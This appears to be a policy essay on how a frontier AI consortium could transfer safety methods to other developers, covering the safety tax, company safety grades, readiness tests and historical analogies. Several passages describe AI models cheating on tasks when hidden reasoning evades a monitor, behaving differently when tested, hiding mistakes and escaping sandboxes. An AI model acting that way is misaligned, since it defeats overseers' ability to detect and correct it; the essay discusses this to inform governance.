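In an invented example, an honest attempt at a programming task earns a model 6 points on average. Cheating earns 10 points, or zero if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 60% of cheating, cheating earns 4 points on average, and training on these scores teaches the model to be honest. If a more capable model hides its reasoning and the monitor catches only 30%, cheating earns 7 points on average, and the same training teaches the model to cheat.

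A consortium that had tested this method only on the older model would teach it to recipients in good faith. Teaching it better wouldn't help, because the consortium itself would need a better method. It might also have to stop training stronger systems until it found one, which would be easier for a consortium than for a company with rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

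In the meantime, the consortium should tell recipients what level of capability each method has worked up to, and how it failed on stronger systems. A method that fails at the frontier may still be good enough for the weaker systems that recipients build first.

### The safety tax

A safety method that works is useless if developers leave it out to avoid the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance they may lose by using it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to Paul Christiano.

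Suppose a developer spends $20 million on safety tests, loses $100 million in sales because the tests delay its launch by two months, and loses another $30 million because its safeguards block some legitimate requests. The safety tax is $150 million. The consortium would save the developer only $10 million by halving the cost of testing, but $50 million by supplying ready-made tests that shorten the delay to one month. A consortium that wants recipients to use its methods should therefore make them fast as well as cheap.

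Jensen and colleagues model a race in which each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^−θ, where:

- *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, and α is how quickly safety improves with that spending.
- *p* is the performance of its system.
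- *A* is how productive its safety work is.
- θ is the size of the safety tax. When θ is high, a better-performing system is much harder to make safe.

For example, suppose θ is 1 and safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. A cautious developer uses 20% of its computing power for safety, and a careless rival of the same size uses 1%. The rival's system performs about 11% better, and the cautious developer has a 47% chance of winning. If a safety transfer doubles *A*, the cautious developer can use only about 6% for safety and keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. The rival's advantage then shrinks to about 3%, and the cautious developer's chance of winning rises to 49%.

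Jensen and colleagues note that the safety tax can be zero or negative where safety helps sales, as with self-driving cars. In such cases developers would probably adopt safety methods without pressure. They have less commercial reason to adopt a method that prevents rare catastrophes or hidden misbehaviour, because customers can't easily see the benefit.

### Which developers adopt published practices

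The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its latest comparison of AI companies in July 2026. It collected evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety | Has it published a safety framework? |
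|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

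Any of the four companies without a framework could have read their rivals' frameworks for free and adapted one. The leading companies also leave out well-known practices. For example, none of the nine ran a human uplift trial on the models in the index. Such a trial measures how much an AI system helps people cause harm by comparing people who use it with people who don't.

The grades are less reliable as evidence of what companies do in private. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and four companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) didn't answer the survey. A company whose models are well behind the frontier may also think it doesn't yet need a policy on catastrophic risk.

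*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

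The median company could therefore have gained 36 points by copying what others had already published. The remaining 46 points would have required stronger commitments than any company had made. By this rough measure, developers lacked good practices and also failed to adopt existing ones.

The gap was widest in governance, which includes who can stop a project and who audits the decision. The best available commitments there would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Other industries worked out much of this decades ago, so ignorance seems unlikely to explain the gap. However, Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

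Companies can also abandon practices they have adopted. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

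Anthropic has long hoped to influence other developers by its example. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains why this may not work. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before publishing the letter. According to the letter, employees of a well-meaning company who believe it is the safest have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that can justify weakening its safety rules. The belief also gives them a reason to think badly of competitors, because the race would be harder to defend if competitors were trustworthy.

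EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes Zarkesh as saying that it is difficult to lead people by example after alienating them. Zarkesh thinks developers also need communication, trust and shared standards. This is one former employee's judgement, and Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency. But a consortium could easily alienate the developers it hoped to lead, since it would owe its monopoly to the belief that they were less careful.

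### Can safety research make a disaster more likely?

If only cautious developers pay the safety tax, new safety methods could help careless developers win. This differs from risk compensation, in which a developer uses a safety method and then builds something more dangerous, because here the careless developer never uses the method at all. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* sets out the argument in four premises. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

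1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers adopt more new safety standards than reckless ones.

On this account, each new standard slows the cautious developers a little more. Investors then move their money to the faster ones, whose AI systems also help build better successors, so a small gap grows large. The post recommends much more policy work, preferably without cutting research.

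More capable AI probably speeds up its own improvement. But the leading developer can't keep all of this advantage, because rivals can copy its ideas or train their models on its models' answers. Zarkesh believes Anthropic sped up Chinese developers in this way.

The post describes its claim that caution slows developers as perhaps its weakest. Anthropic's recent delay in pretraining supports the claim, as does its decision to move many researchers from capabilities to safety. The post also cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. However, a serious accident could delay a reckless developer more than testing would have. The post's response is that an advanced misaligned system might behave well until it was too late for anyone to learn from a setback.

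If two developers build equally powerful systems, the reckless one is more likely to cause a catastrophe. But a careful developer at the frontier could easily be more dangerous than a careless one several years behind. The models in Mills' report belong to the two companies with the best scores in the July index.

The index also supports the premise that developers adopt safety standards unevenly. But the conclusion follows only if adoption is very uneven and the cautious developers lose a lot of ground. In an invented example, two developers are equally likely to lead, and only the leader can cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 5% if the cautious developer leads and 20% if the reckless one does. A new method cuts the risk by 60% for anyone who uses it.

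| Who uses the method | Cautious developer's chance of leading | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 12.5% |
| Only the cautious developer, at a high cost | 30% | 14.6% |
| Only the cautious developer, at a low cost | 45% | 11.9% |
| Both | 50% | 5.0% |

The method raises the overall risk only if it cuts the cautious developer's chance of leading to below about 42%. That seems possible if small delays compound, but it would require a large safety tax. In the example based on Jensen and colleagues' model, the cautious developer still had a 47% chance of leading when it used 20% of its computing power for safety.

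The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a similar worry with a different argument. They assume that AI systems will inevitably fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. Under those assumptions, safety work does more harm than good. The conclusion depends heavily on failure being inevitable. Suppose that without safety work, a system would certainly fail early and do 10 units of harm. If safety work let the system become powerful enough for a failure to do 100 units of harm, but reduced the chance of failure to 5%, the expected harm would fall from 10 units to 5.

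### Cheaper methods and specific rules

The best reply to the forum post is that a safety transfer changes two of the conditions the post relies on. It makes safety methods less burdensome, so cautious developers fall less far behind when they use them. It also gives regulators something specific to require, so reckless developers can't simply ignore the methods. In the example above, getting both developers to use the method cuts the chance of disaster from 12.5% to 5%.

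Regulators find it hard to enforce a general duty to be careful. They can much more easily check whether a developer has filtered its training data with an approved tool, run a set list of tests and reported every score. If several recipients have reproduced a method, regulators also have a good answer to a company that calls the requirement impractical.

Laws already refer to companies' safety frameworks. Developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests legal pressure works, although the new frameworks still have vague thresholds and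 few independent audits. Mistral, the leading European developer, had no framework and came last in the institute's index.

A consortium should avoid a weakness in California's rule, which penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that most of these frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, so the rule rewards vague promises. The fine is also small compared with the safety tax. In the earlier example, a developer that saved $120 million by skipping its tests would still be $119 million ahead after paying a $1 million penalty.

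Specific rules go out of date, and developers may do only what they require. Such rules can also favour some companies over others. Zarkesh argues that OpenAI's proposal to limit development according to how well models predict text may suit OpenAI's competitive position. The consortium should expect recipients to support whichever rules hurt their rivals most, and ask regulators to review each rule regularly.

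Subsidies can also reduce the burden on cautious developers, but they can backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the computing power of a much more cautious developer usually makes a race safer, while subsidising one that is only slightly more cautious often makes it more dangerous. The developer can spend part of the subsidy on performance, which makes its system harder to keep safe. The consortium would do better to pay for tests and safety staff, and to make the money conditional on results it can check.

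### Obedient systems with harmful operators

An operator is the person or organisation that gives an AI system its instructions. Most alignment methods make the system do what its developer or operator wants, so they offer little protection if the operator wants to defraud people or suppress political opponents.

Better methods may even help such an operator. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps. An AI agent that carries out each step correctly 80% of the time completes the whole fraud about 11% of the time. If a new training method raises the agent's reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

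One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thinks alignment already works "too well" in this sense, citing models that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs and models that comply with requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers who want models to refuse harmful requests might call both cases failures of alignment. But a method that trains a model only to please or obey people would not prevent either.

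Developers can restrict what their customers do by checking their identities, monitoring suspicious use, and training models to refuse certain requests. But they may know much less about what a powerful customer does. After a strike in the American campaign against Iran reportedly killed around 120 children, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role. According to the institute, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

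Refusing a customer can also be expensive. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use. A recipient that needs its own government's money or permission may find refusing even harder.

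None of these safeguards restrains a recipient that has harmful aims, because the recipient holds the model weights and can turn off the monitoring or retrain the model to stop refusing. Restrictions on such a recipient have to come from outside. The consortium could ban specific uses in its treaty, inspect records of how recipients use their systems, and split control of the weights among several parties, as Forethought proposes for its founding members. It could also offer a government it distrusts access to a monitored system on the consortium's own computers instead of permission to build one.

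Members would have to agree on which uses to ban. They could probably agree on biological weapons and large-scale fraud, but military targeting and domestic surveillance would be much harder because some members already use AI for both. The consortium should agree on the list before it starts teaching, when no member is yet defending a particular recipient.

### New designs outside the tested conditions

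A method that works in one system can fail in its successor. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without testing it on the new rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the space the software allotted for it.

AI developers have similar trouble transferring methods to new systems. Data filtering worked well in small models built from scratch, but it removed only about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking. A recipient might also make a change that seems unrelated to safety, such as letting a model reason in lists of numbers instead of words because this is faster. A monitor that reads written reasoning would then have nothing to read, and the recipient might mistake the lack of warnings for good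 behaviour.

The consortium should therefore state the conditions in which it has tested each method, and require recipients to test the method again when they leave those conditions. Reasonable triggers would include:

- training a system with much more computation than any on which the method has worked
- changing the type of model or the way it reasons
- using much more reinforcement learning, which could give the model new ways to cheat
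- giving the model new tools or permissions, such as access to a company's payments
- using the model in languages or subjects that the earlier tests didn't cover
- combining the method with another that might interfere with it.

Recipients sometimes need to retest even when they haven't changed anything. Stelling and colleagues point out that an unchanged model's safeguards can become inadequate if attackers discover new techniques or people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

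Retesting adds to the safety tax, so the consortium should keep the burden manageable. If a full set of tests takes six weeks, a recipient that updates its model every month will never finish testing one version before releasing the next. The recipient could run a one-day check on every update and the full set only when an update meets one of the triggers.

A recipient with a new design should start with small versions, when the design is still easy to change. Suppose a probe detects 95% of a model's false statements in the smallest version, 90% in a version trained with ten times as much computation, and 80% in one trained with a hundred times as much. A recipient that tested only the smallest version would expect the probe to miss one false statement in 20. The three results suggest that it will miss more than one in five in the next version, so the recipient should improve the probe or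 find another check before training that version.

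## Deciding when a recipient may build frontier systems

A recipient that has learned the consortium's methods will eventually ask for permission to build frontier systems. If the consortium agrees before the recipient is prepared, the recipient may build something it can't control. But a recipient kept waiting too long may lose patience and build without permission.

### A date, a test or both

The founding treaty could set a date for the ban to end. Recipients could then plan their data centres and hiring years ahead, and the consortium couldn't delay their permission to build. But a developer that hadn't learned the safety methods would get capability rights on the same day as everyone else, so it would have little reason to spend money on learning them.

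A readiness test supplies that reason, and it lets a well-prepared recipient start before a slow one. But a test alone has no end date, so recipients can't plan around it, and whoever grades it can keep every competitor out. The ban may also fail while everyone waits.

The treaty could combine the two by setting a date from which recipients may apply, a test they must pass, and a deadline for deciding each application. Forethought's draft treaty already has a review date, which could become the first day for applications.

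| Rule | A recipient that is ready early | A recipient that isn't ready | A consortium that wants to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Waits for the date | Gets rights anyway | Can't delay |
| Readiness test | Gets rights at once | Waits | Can delay indefinitely |
| Application date, test and decision deadline | Applies on the date | Waits and applies again | Has to refuse by the deadline and give reasons |

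The combination seems best, mainly because it is the only rule in the table that neither rewards unprepared recipients nor lets the consortium stay silent.

The decision still depends on how well the test separates ready recipients from unready ones. Suppose 20 recipients apply, of which 12 are ready and eight are not, and the test passes 90% of ready recipients and 25% of unready ones. About 11 ready recipients and two unready ones will pass. Retakes increase the number of unready recipients who pass, since each has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. Assessors should therefore count earlier failures as evidence that a recipient is not ready, and ask what it has changed since.

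A small initial increase in a recipient's compute limit reduces the damage from a wrong decision. If outsiders may train with up to 10²⁷ FLOP and the consortium trains with 10²⁸, a successful recipient could start at 2 × 10²⁷ and double its limit after every six months without a serious failure. It would pass the consortium's current level after 18 months, and some of its mistakes would probably appear in smaller systems first.

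### What recipients should have to demonstrate

Assessors need documents to find out what a recipient intends to do, but a company can buy well-written policies from a consultant. Assessors should therefore also watch the recipient do work that uses each of the four kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Documents | Demonstration | How a recipient could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Which methods it will use, and the conditions in which each has worked | Repair a small model that assessors have trained to misbehave | Hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it |
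| Evaluation tools | A test plan, registered in advance | Find the flawed models in a mixed set | Call every model flawed, or get the answers from an earlier applicant |
| Security practices | Building plans, staff checks and access rules | Stop a hired team from stealing a decoy file | Guard the decoy better than the real weights |
| Incident records | A reporting procedure and a register of incidents | Notice and report faults that assessors have planted | File many trivial reports and leave out the embarrassing ones |

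For the alignment test, assessors might train a model to conceal its mistakes when it writes financial reports, and tell the recipient only that something is wrong. The recipient would have two months to find and fix the problem. It could cheat by training the model to behave well only on financial tasks, so the assessors should check the repaired model on medical records or another subject the recipient hasn't seen. They should also insist that the people who do the repair later work on the frontier system, because otherwise a recipient could hire a few experts just for the two months of the test.

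For the evaluation test, assessors could supply eight models, four of which have a hidden flaw. A recipient that knew there were four would have a 1 in 70 chance of guessing which ones. If it didn't know the number, the chance would be 1 in 256. The assessors should deduct marks for false alarms, because a recipient that called all eight models flawed would otherwise get full marks for detection. They would also need new models for each applicant.

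In the security test, the decoy should sit on the machines that will hold the real weights, and the assessors should choose what the attackers may try. The attack could come at any time within a year, so that the recipient can't raise its defences just for the test. A pass would be good evidence of security against criminals but much weaker evidence of security against the most capable state agencies, whose resources no hired team could match.

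Assessors can use the incident test to estimate how many incidents a recipient overlooks. Suppose they plant 20 harmless faults over six months, such as a log that stops recording, and the recipient reports 14 of them, or 70%. If it also reported 35 real incidents in that time, the true number was probably around 50 (35 ÷ 0.7), and it missed about 15. The estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as planted ones, and that the recipient reports everything it notices. Assessors can check the second assumption by comparing a sample of its reports with the original computer logs.

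A recipient could still behave well only while the assessors are there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a partial remedy in which every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. A consortium could place evaluators with each recipient for the six months before a decision.

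Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. That is a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme, but it applies less to a recipient that is waiting for capability rights, because it could be denied permission after a bad report. Once the recipient's limit has been raised, the consortium would need another penalty, such as the power to lower it again.

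A recipient could also pass every part of the test honestly with methods that don't work on frontier systems. No readiness test can make up for ineffective methods, and the consortium would have to withhold the right to build these systems from everyone and stop its own training.

### Weakened bacteria after Asilomar

Biologists once had to wait for a safety technology before they could do certain experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that the bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of the gut microbe *E. coli*, might escape and spread a harmful gene. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of this work.

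In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead with ordinary care, some riskier experiments would have to wait for bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and a few were too dangerous to do for the time being.

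The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules in June 1976. For many experiments with mammalian genes, researchers had to use certified weakened bacteria as hosts unless their laboratory had much stronger physical barriers. The standard was that fewer than one in 100 million of the bacteria should survive outside the laboratory with the added DNA.

Roy Curtiss's team at the University of Alabama built the first such host. An early version lacked a substance it needed for its cell wall, which should have killed it, but it survived by coating itself in a different substance, so the team had to disable that ability as well. NIH certified the finished strain, χ1776, late in 1976, nearly two years after the conference.

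Some researchers grew impatient with the wait. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH's advisers had approved but NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier. No evidence of danger appeared, so NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments.

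For a consortium, the encouraging part is that scientists tied permission to a specific safety technology, waited for it, and then got permission. The comparison fails in at least three ways:

- Curtiss's team could measure survival directly, and bacteria don't behave differently because someone is testing them. Capable AI models sometimes do.
- A laboratory could order the weakened strain and get most of the protection with it. An alignment method protects people only if the recipient applies it properly to each new system.
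- The danger turned out to be much smaller than many scientists had feared, so NIH could relax its rules as researchers learned more. AI developers may learn the opposite.

The money at stake was also smaller, although the race for insulin already tempted people to hurry.

### The nuclear agency's Milestones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its Milestones approach in 2007 for countries that want a first nuclear power plant. It lists 19 areas in which a country has to prepare, including law, an independent regulator, staff training, emergency planning, finance and waste. The work falls into three phases, each of which ends in a milestone:

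1. The country is ready to make an informed commitment to nuclear power.
2. It is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract for a plant.
3. It is ready to start up and operate the plant.

The IAEA expects the whole process to take 10 to 15 years. A country first assesses itself and can then invite a team of foreign experts to check the result and recommend improvements.

The United Arab Emirates is the best-known success. It announced its nuclear policy in April 2008, set up a regulator in 2009 and ordered four South Korean reactors that December. An IAEA team reviewed its preparations in January 2011, construction began in July 2012, and in 2018 another team reviewed its readiness to operate. The builders had finished most of the first reactor by then, but the operator delayed the start, partly to give its staff more training. The regulator granted a licence in February 2020, and the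 reactor started up that August.

The Emirates had to build institutions as well as learn techniques, and an almost finished plant stood idle while its staff prepared. A consortium could copy both of these. AI recipients may also have expensive data centres ready long before their staff are, so the consortium should expect strong pressure to let recipients switch them on.

But the IAEA only advises. The national regulator issues the licence, and a country can go ahead without inviting the agency. The IAEA also has no reactors to protect from competition, whereas a consortium would be judging its future rivals. Reactor technology changes slowly enough for a country to spend 12 years preparing for it, and the Emirates could buy a design that South Korea was already building for itself. An AI recipient that took 12 years would be preparing for systems that nobody built any more, and once ready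 it would probably want to design its own.

### Who should judge

The consortium's staff know the methods best and could most easily spot a recipient that was faking, but they also have the most to lose from new competitors. The recipient's own government has the opposite problem, since it may want a national AI company badly enough to overlook defects.

Dividing the work would reduce both biases. The consortium could write the tests and supply the models for them. Independent assessors could run the tests, paid from a common fund so that they don't depend on the recipient for their next contract. A panel of governments with no share in the consortium's profits could then decide whether the recipient may build frontier systems. The treaty should name who makes the final decision and who can suspend it, because the Future of Life Institute found that even AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes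 don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

Three of the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a body that could do some of this. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the plan at the end of that month was for the authority to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not set out its enforcement powers.

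The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, the authority would copy FINRA's self-regulation but not its government supervision.

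*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's article for a Chinese financial news site, lists other unsettled questions. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which some members think has too few resources. It also hadn't settled the rules for membership. The group didn't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers at first, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers who have no part in writing the standards.

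That worry would be much more serious if such a body granted capability rights, because its founders would be choosing their own competitors. Some people already distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

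A consortium could still use the authority's work. It could draw its assessors from the certified auditors, and shared standards for incident reports would save recipients from learning a new format.

### A consortium that is never satisfied

Critics of a readiness test can object that the consortium will always find another reason to refuse, because it profits from its monopoly, knows more than anyone who might contradict it, and can use safety as an excuse that outsiders find hard to check.

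Cautious officials at the consortium will refuse too often, even if they are honest and mean well. If they approve a recipient that later causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, but if they turn away one that would have been safe, nobody will ever find out.

In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which he said increased the imbalance of power (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that anyone who really wants to slow AI's self-improvement should instead bar the leading company from using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it.

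The most obvious reply to the objection is to use outside assessors, who would prevent the consortium from marking down a recipient it dislikes. But the assessors would need the consortium's models and private tasks to run the test, so the consortium could obstruct them by withholding access. The treaty should give assessors a right to access both.

Published criteria would make it harder for the consortium to raise the requirements while a recipient is trying to meet them. A recipient that scores 60 when the pass mark is 70 will never pass if its score and the pass mark both rise by 10 points a year. Assessors should therefore judge each application by the criteria in force when it was submitted, unless they agree that a new incident has revealed a serious danger. The consortium should also have to take its own test, because failing would show that either the test is too strict or the consortium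 shouldn't be building frontier systems.

Good criteria are hard to write. 凤凰网's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese summary of Amodei's September essay, gives an example. Once a model can break out of most common sandboxes, its developer would have to show that the model won't easily escape, take over other machines without permission or use the ability in real attacks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone can apply such rules neatly yet. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland expects contested judgements whenever a government decides whether to block a model, but still prefers this to trusting the companies. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that developers may use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

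This seems right for the hardest question, whether a frontier system will be safe. Most of the four demonstrations concern something narrower, such as whether a recipient found the flawed models or kept attackers away from a file. Assessors can write fairly precise criteria for those, publish them with sample tasks, and keep the real tasks private. Where assessors can't judge the remaining risk, a low computing limit on the recipient's first systems can partly make up for that.

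Deadlines stop the consortium from refusing by doing nothing. If it hasn't decided within six months, the case could go to the outside panel, which would have two more months to decide. The panel is needed because automatic approval would be dangerous and automatic refusal would reward delay. Deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the agency disputed their analysis. The panel should be able to extend a deadline once, for a stated reason.

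Appeals help when the assessors have made a mistake. A rejected recipient could ask the panel for a new test by different assessors, or argue that the consortium applied the criteria wrongly. The panel should publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, so that other recipients can learn what their own preparations lack.

A consortium might still put up with all this if it lost nothing by delaying. The treaty could adapt Howard's idea and require the consortium to stop training more capable systems whenever it misses a deadline, so that stalling would no longer increase its lead.

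None of these rules can bind a consortium if its strongest members decide to ignore them. The United States did accept a smaller share of the votes in Intelsat when the interim agreements ended. This is mild evidence that a dominant founder will sometimes give up power on schedule, but the United States had much less to lose than the strongest members of a frontier AI consortium would.

### Why one handover isn't enough

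Methods will keep changing while recipients learn them. In a hypothetical timetable, a recipient needs nine months to learn an alignment method, but the consortium releases a new version every six months, with version 1 at the start, version 2 in month 6 and so on.

If the consortium shares only version 1, the recipient will master it in month 9, when it is three months out of date. If frontier development opens in month 12, the recipient will start building with version 1 just as the consortium moves to version 3. A year later, the recipient will be four versions behind.

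Continuing the transfer helps, but how much depends on how the teaching works:

| Arrangement | Versions behind in the third year |
|---|---|
| One handover, with no updates | 4 to 5 |
| One team, which learns the newest version from scratch each time it finishes one | 1 to 3 |
| Two teams, which take alternate versions as they come out | 1 to 2 |
| Two teams, which start three months before each release | 1 |
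| One team, which needs nine months for version 1 but only four for each update | 0 to 1 |

The last arrangement does best with half the staff. The consortium should therefore make new versions easy to learn for people who know the old one, by explaining what changed and why, and by keeping the same software where it can. Early access also helps, though recipients might then learn methods that the consortium later abandons.

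On this timetable, a recipient that needs nine months to master each version will never qualify if the readiness test requires mastery of the current one, even if the consortium is sincere. The criteria should accept a version for, say, 12 months after its replacement appears, unless someone finds a dangerous fault in it. In the example, a recipient that masters version 1 in month 9 and gets a decision six months later would still qualify, because version 1 would count until month 18.

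A recipient that is one version behind on safety methods may be safe enough if it is building weaker systems than the consortium, but it becomes less safe as its computing limit rises. The consortium could therefore require a recent version for each increase in the limit, and make how quickly a recipient absorbs updates part of the test. Urgent repairs need a faster route than the release of a new version. If the consortium finds that version 4 teaches models to hide their mistakes, it should tell recipients using that version within days, even if version 5 isn't ready.

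The consortium has to keep teaching safety methods after recipients are allowed to build frontier systems, even though they will then be its competitors and it will have less reason to teach them well. The treaty should require this in advance, with a budget and dates. Permission to build frontier systems could last a year at a time and lapse if a recipient stopped accepting safety updates.

A recipient with valid rights should also remain liable for any harm it causes. Amodei takes this view of AI law generally. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his view that a company that complies with the rules should still have to pay if it fails to take reasonable care. Without this liability, a recipient could treat a pass as permission to ignore risks that assessors hadn't tested.

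### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on a more informal way of spreading safety methods, in which Anthropic would publish its technical innovations and other companies could adopt them. Competition for staff would add some pressure. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

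This is a plausible way to spread practices that recruits and customers can see, and it needs no treaty. It seems less suited to unpublished methods, or to developers that don't compete for the same staff. Mowshowitz objects that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead others this way, which encourages them to race too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

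The essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. None of the five is a duty to teach safety methods to other developers.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. During the wait, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The wait restricts what developers do with a model they already have and, unlike the closed phase, keeps nobody out of frontier development.

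A 90-day wait could still help recipients keep up. If it added its full length to each six-month cycle in the timetable, the consortium would replace its methods every nine months, and a recipient could master each version just as the next one came out. The real effect would probably be smaller, since developers could continue their research with older models. In Lifland's model, a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain estimates.

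Anthropic has begun with much less. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks, slightly less than a recipient in the timetable would need to get a third of the way through one method.

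A consortium without rivals could choose its pace more freely. In a television interview described in 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei said that outside evaluators could help set the limit by telling companies what pace the evaluators can keep up with. Recipients could tell the consortium the same about themselves. If most of them needed nine months to absorb a new method, the consortium could wait at least that long before training a system that made the method obsolete.
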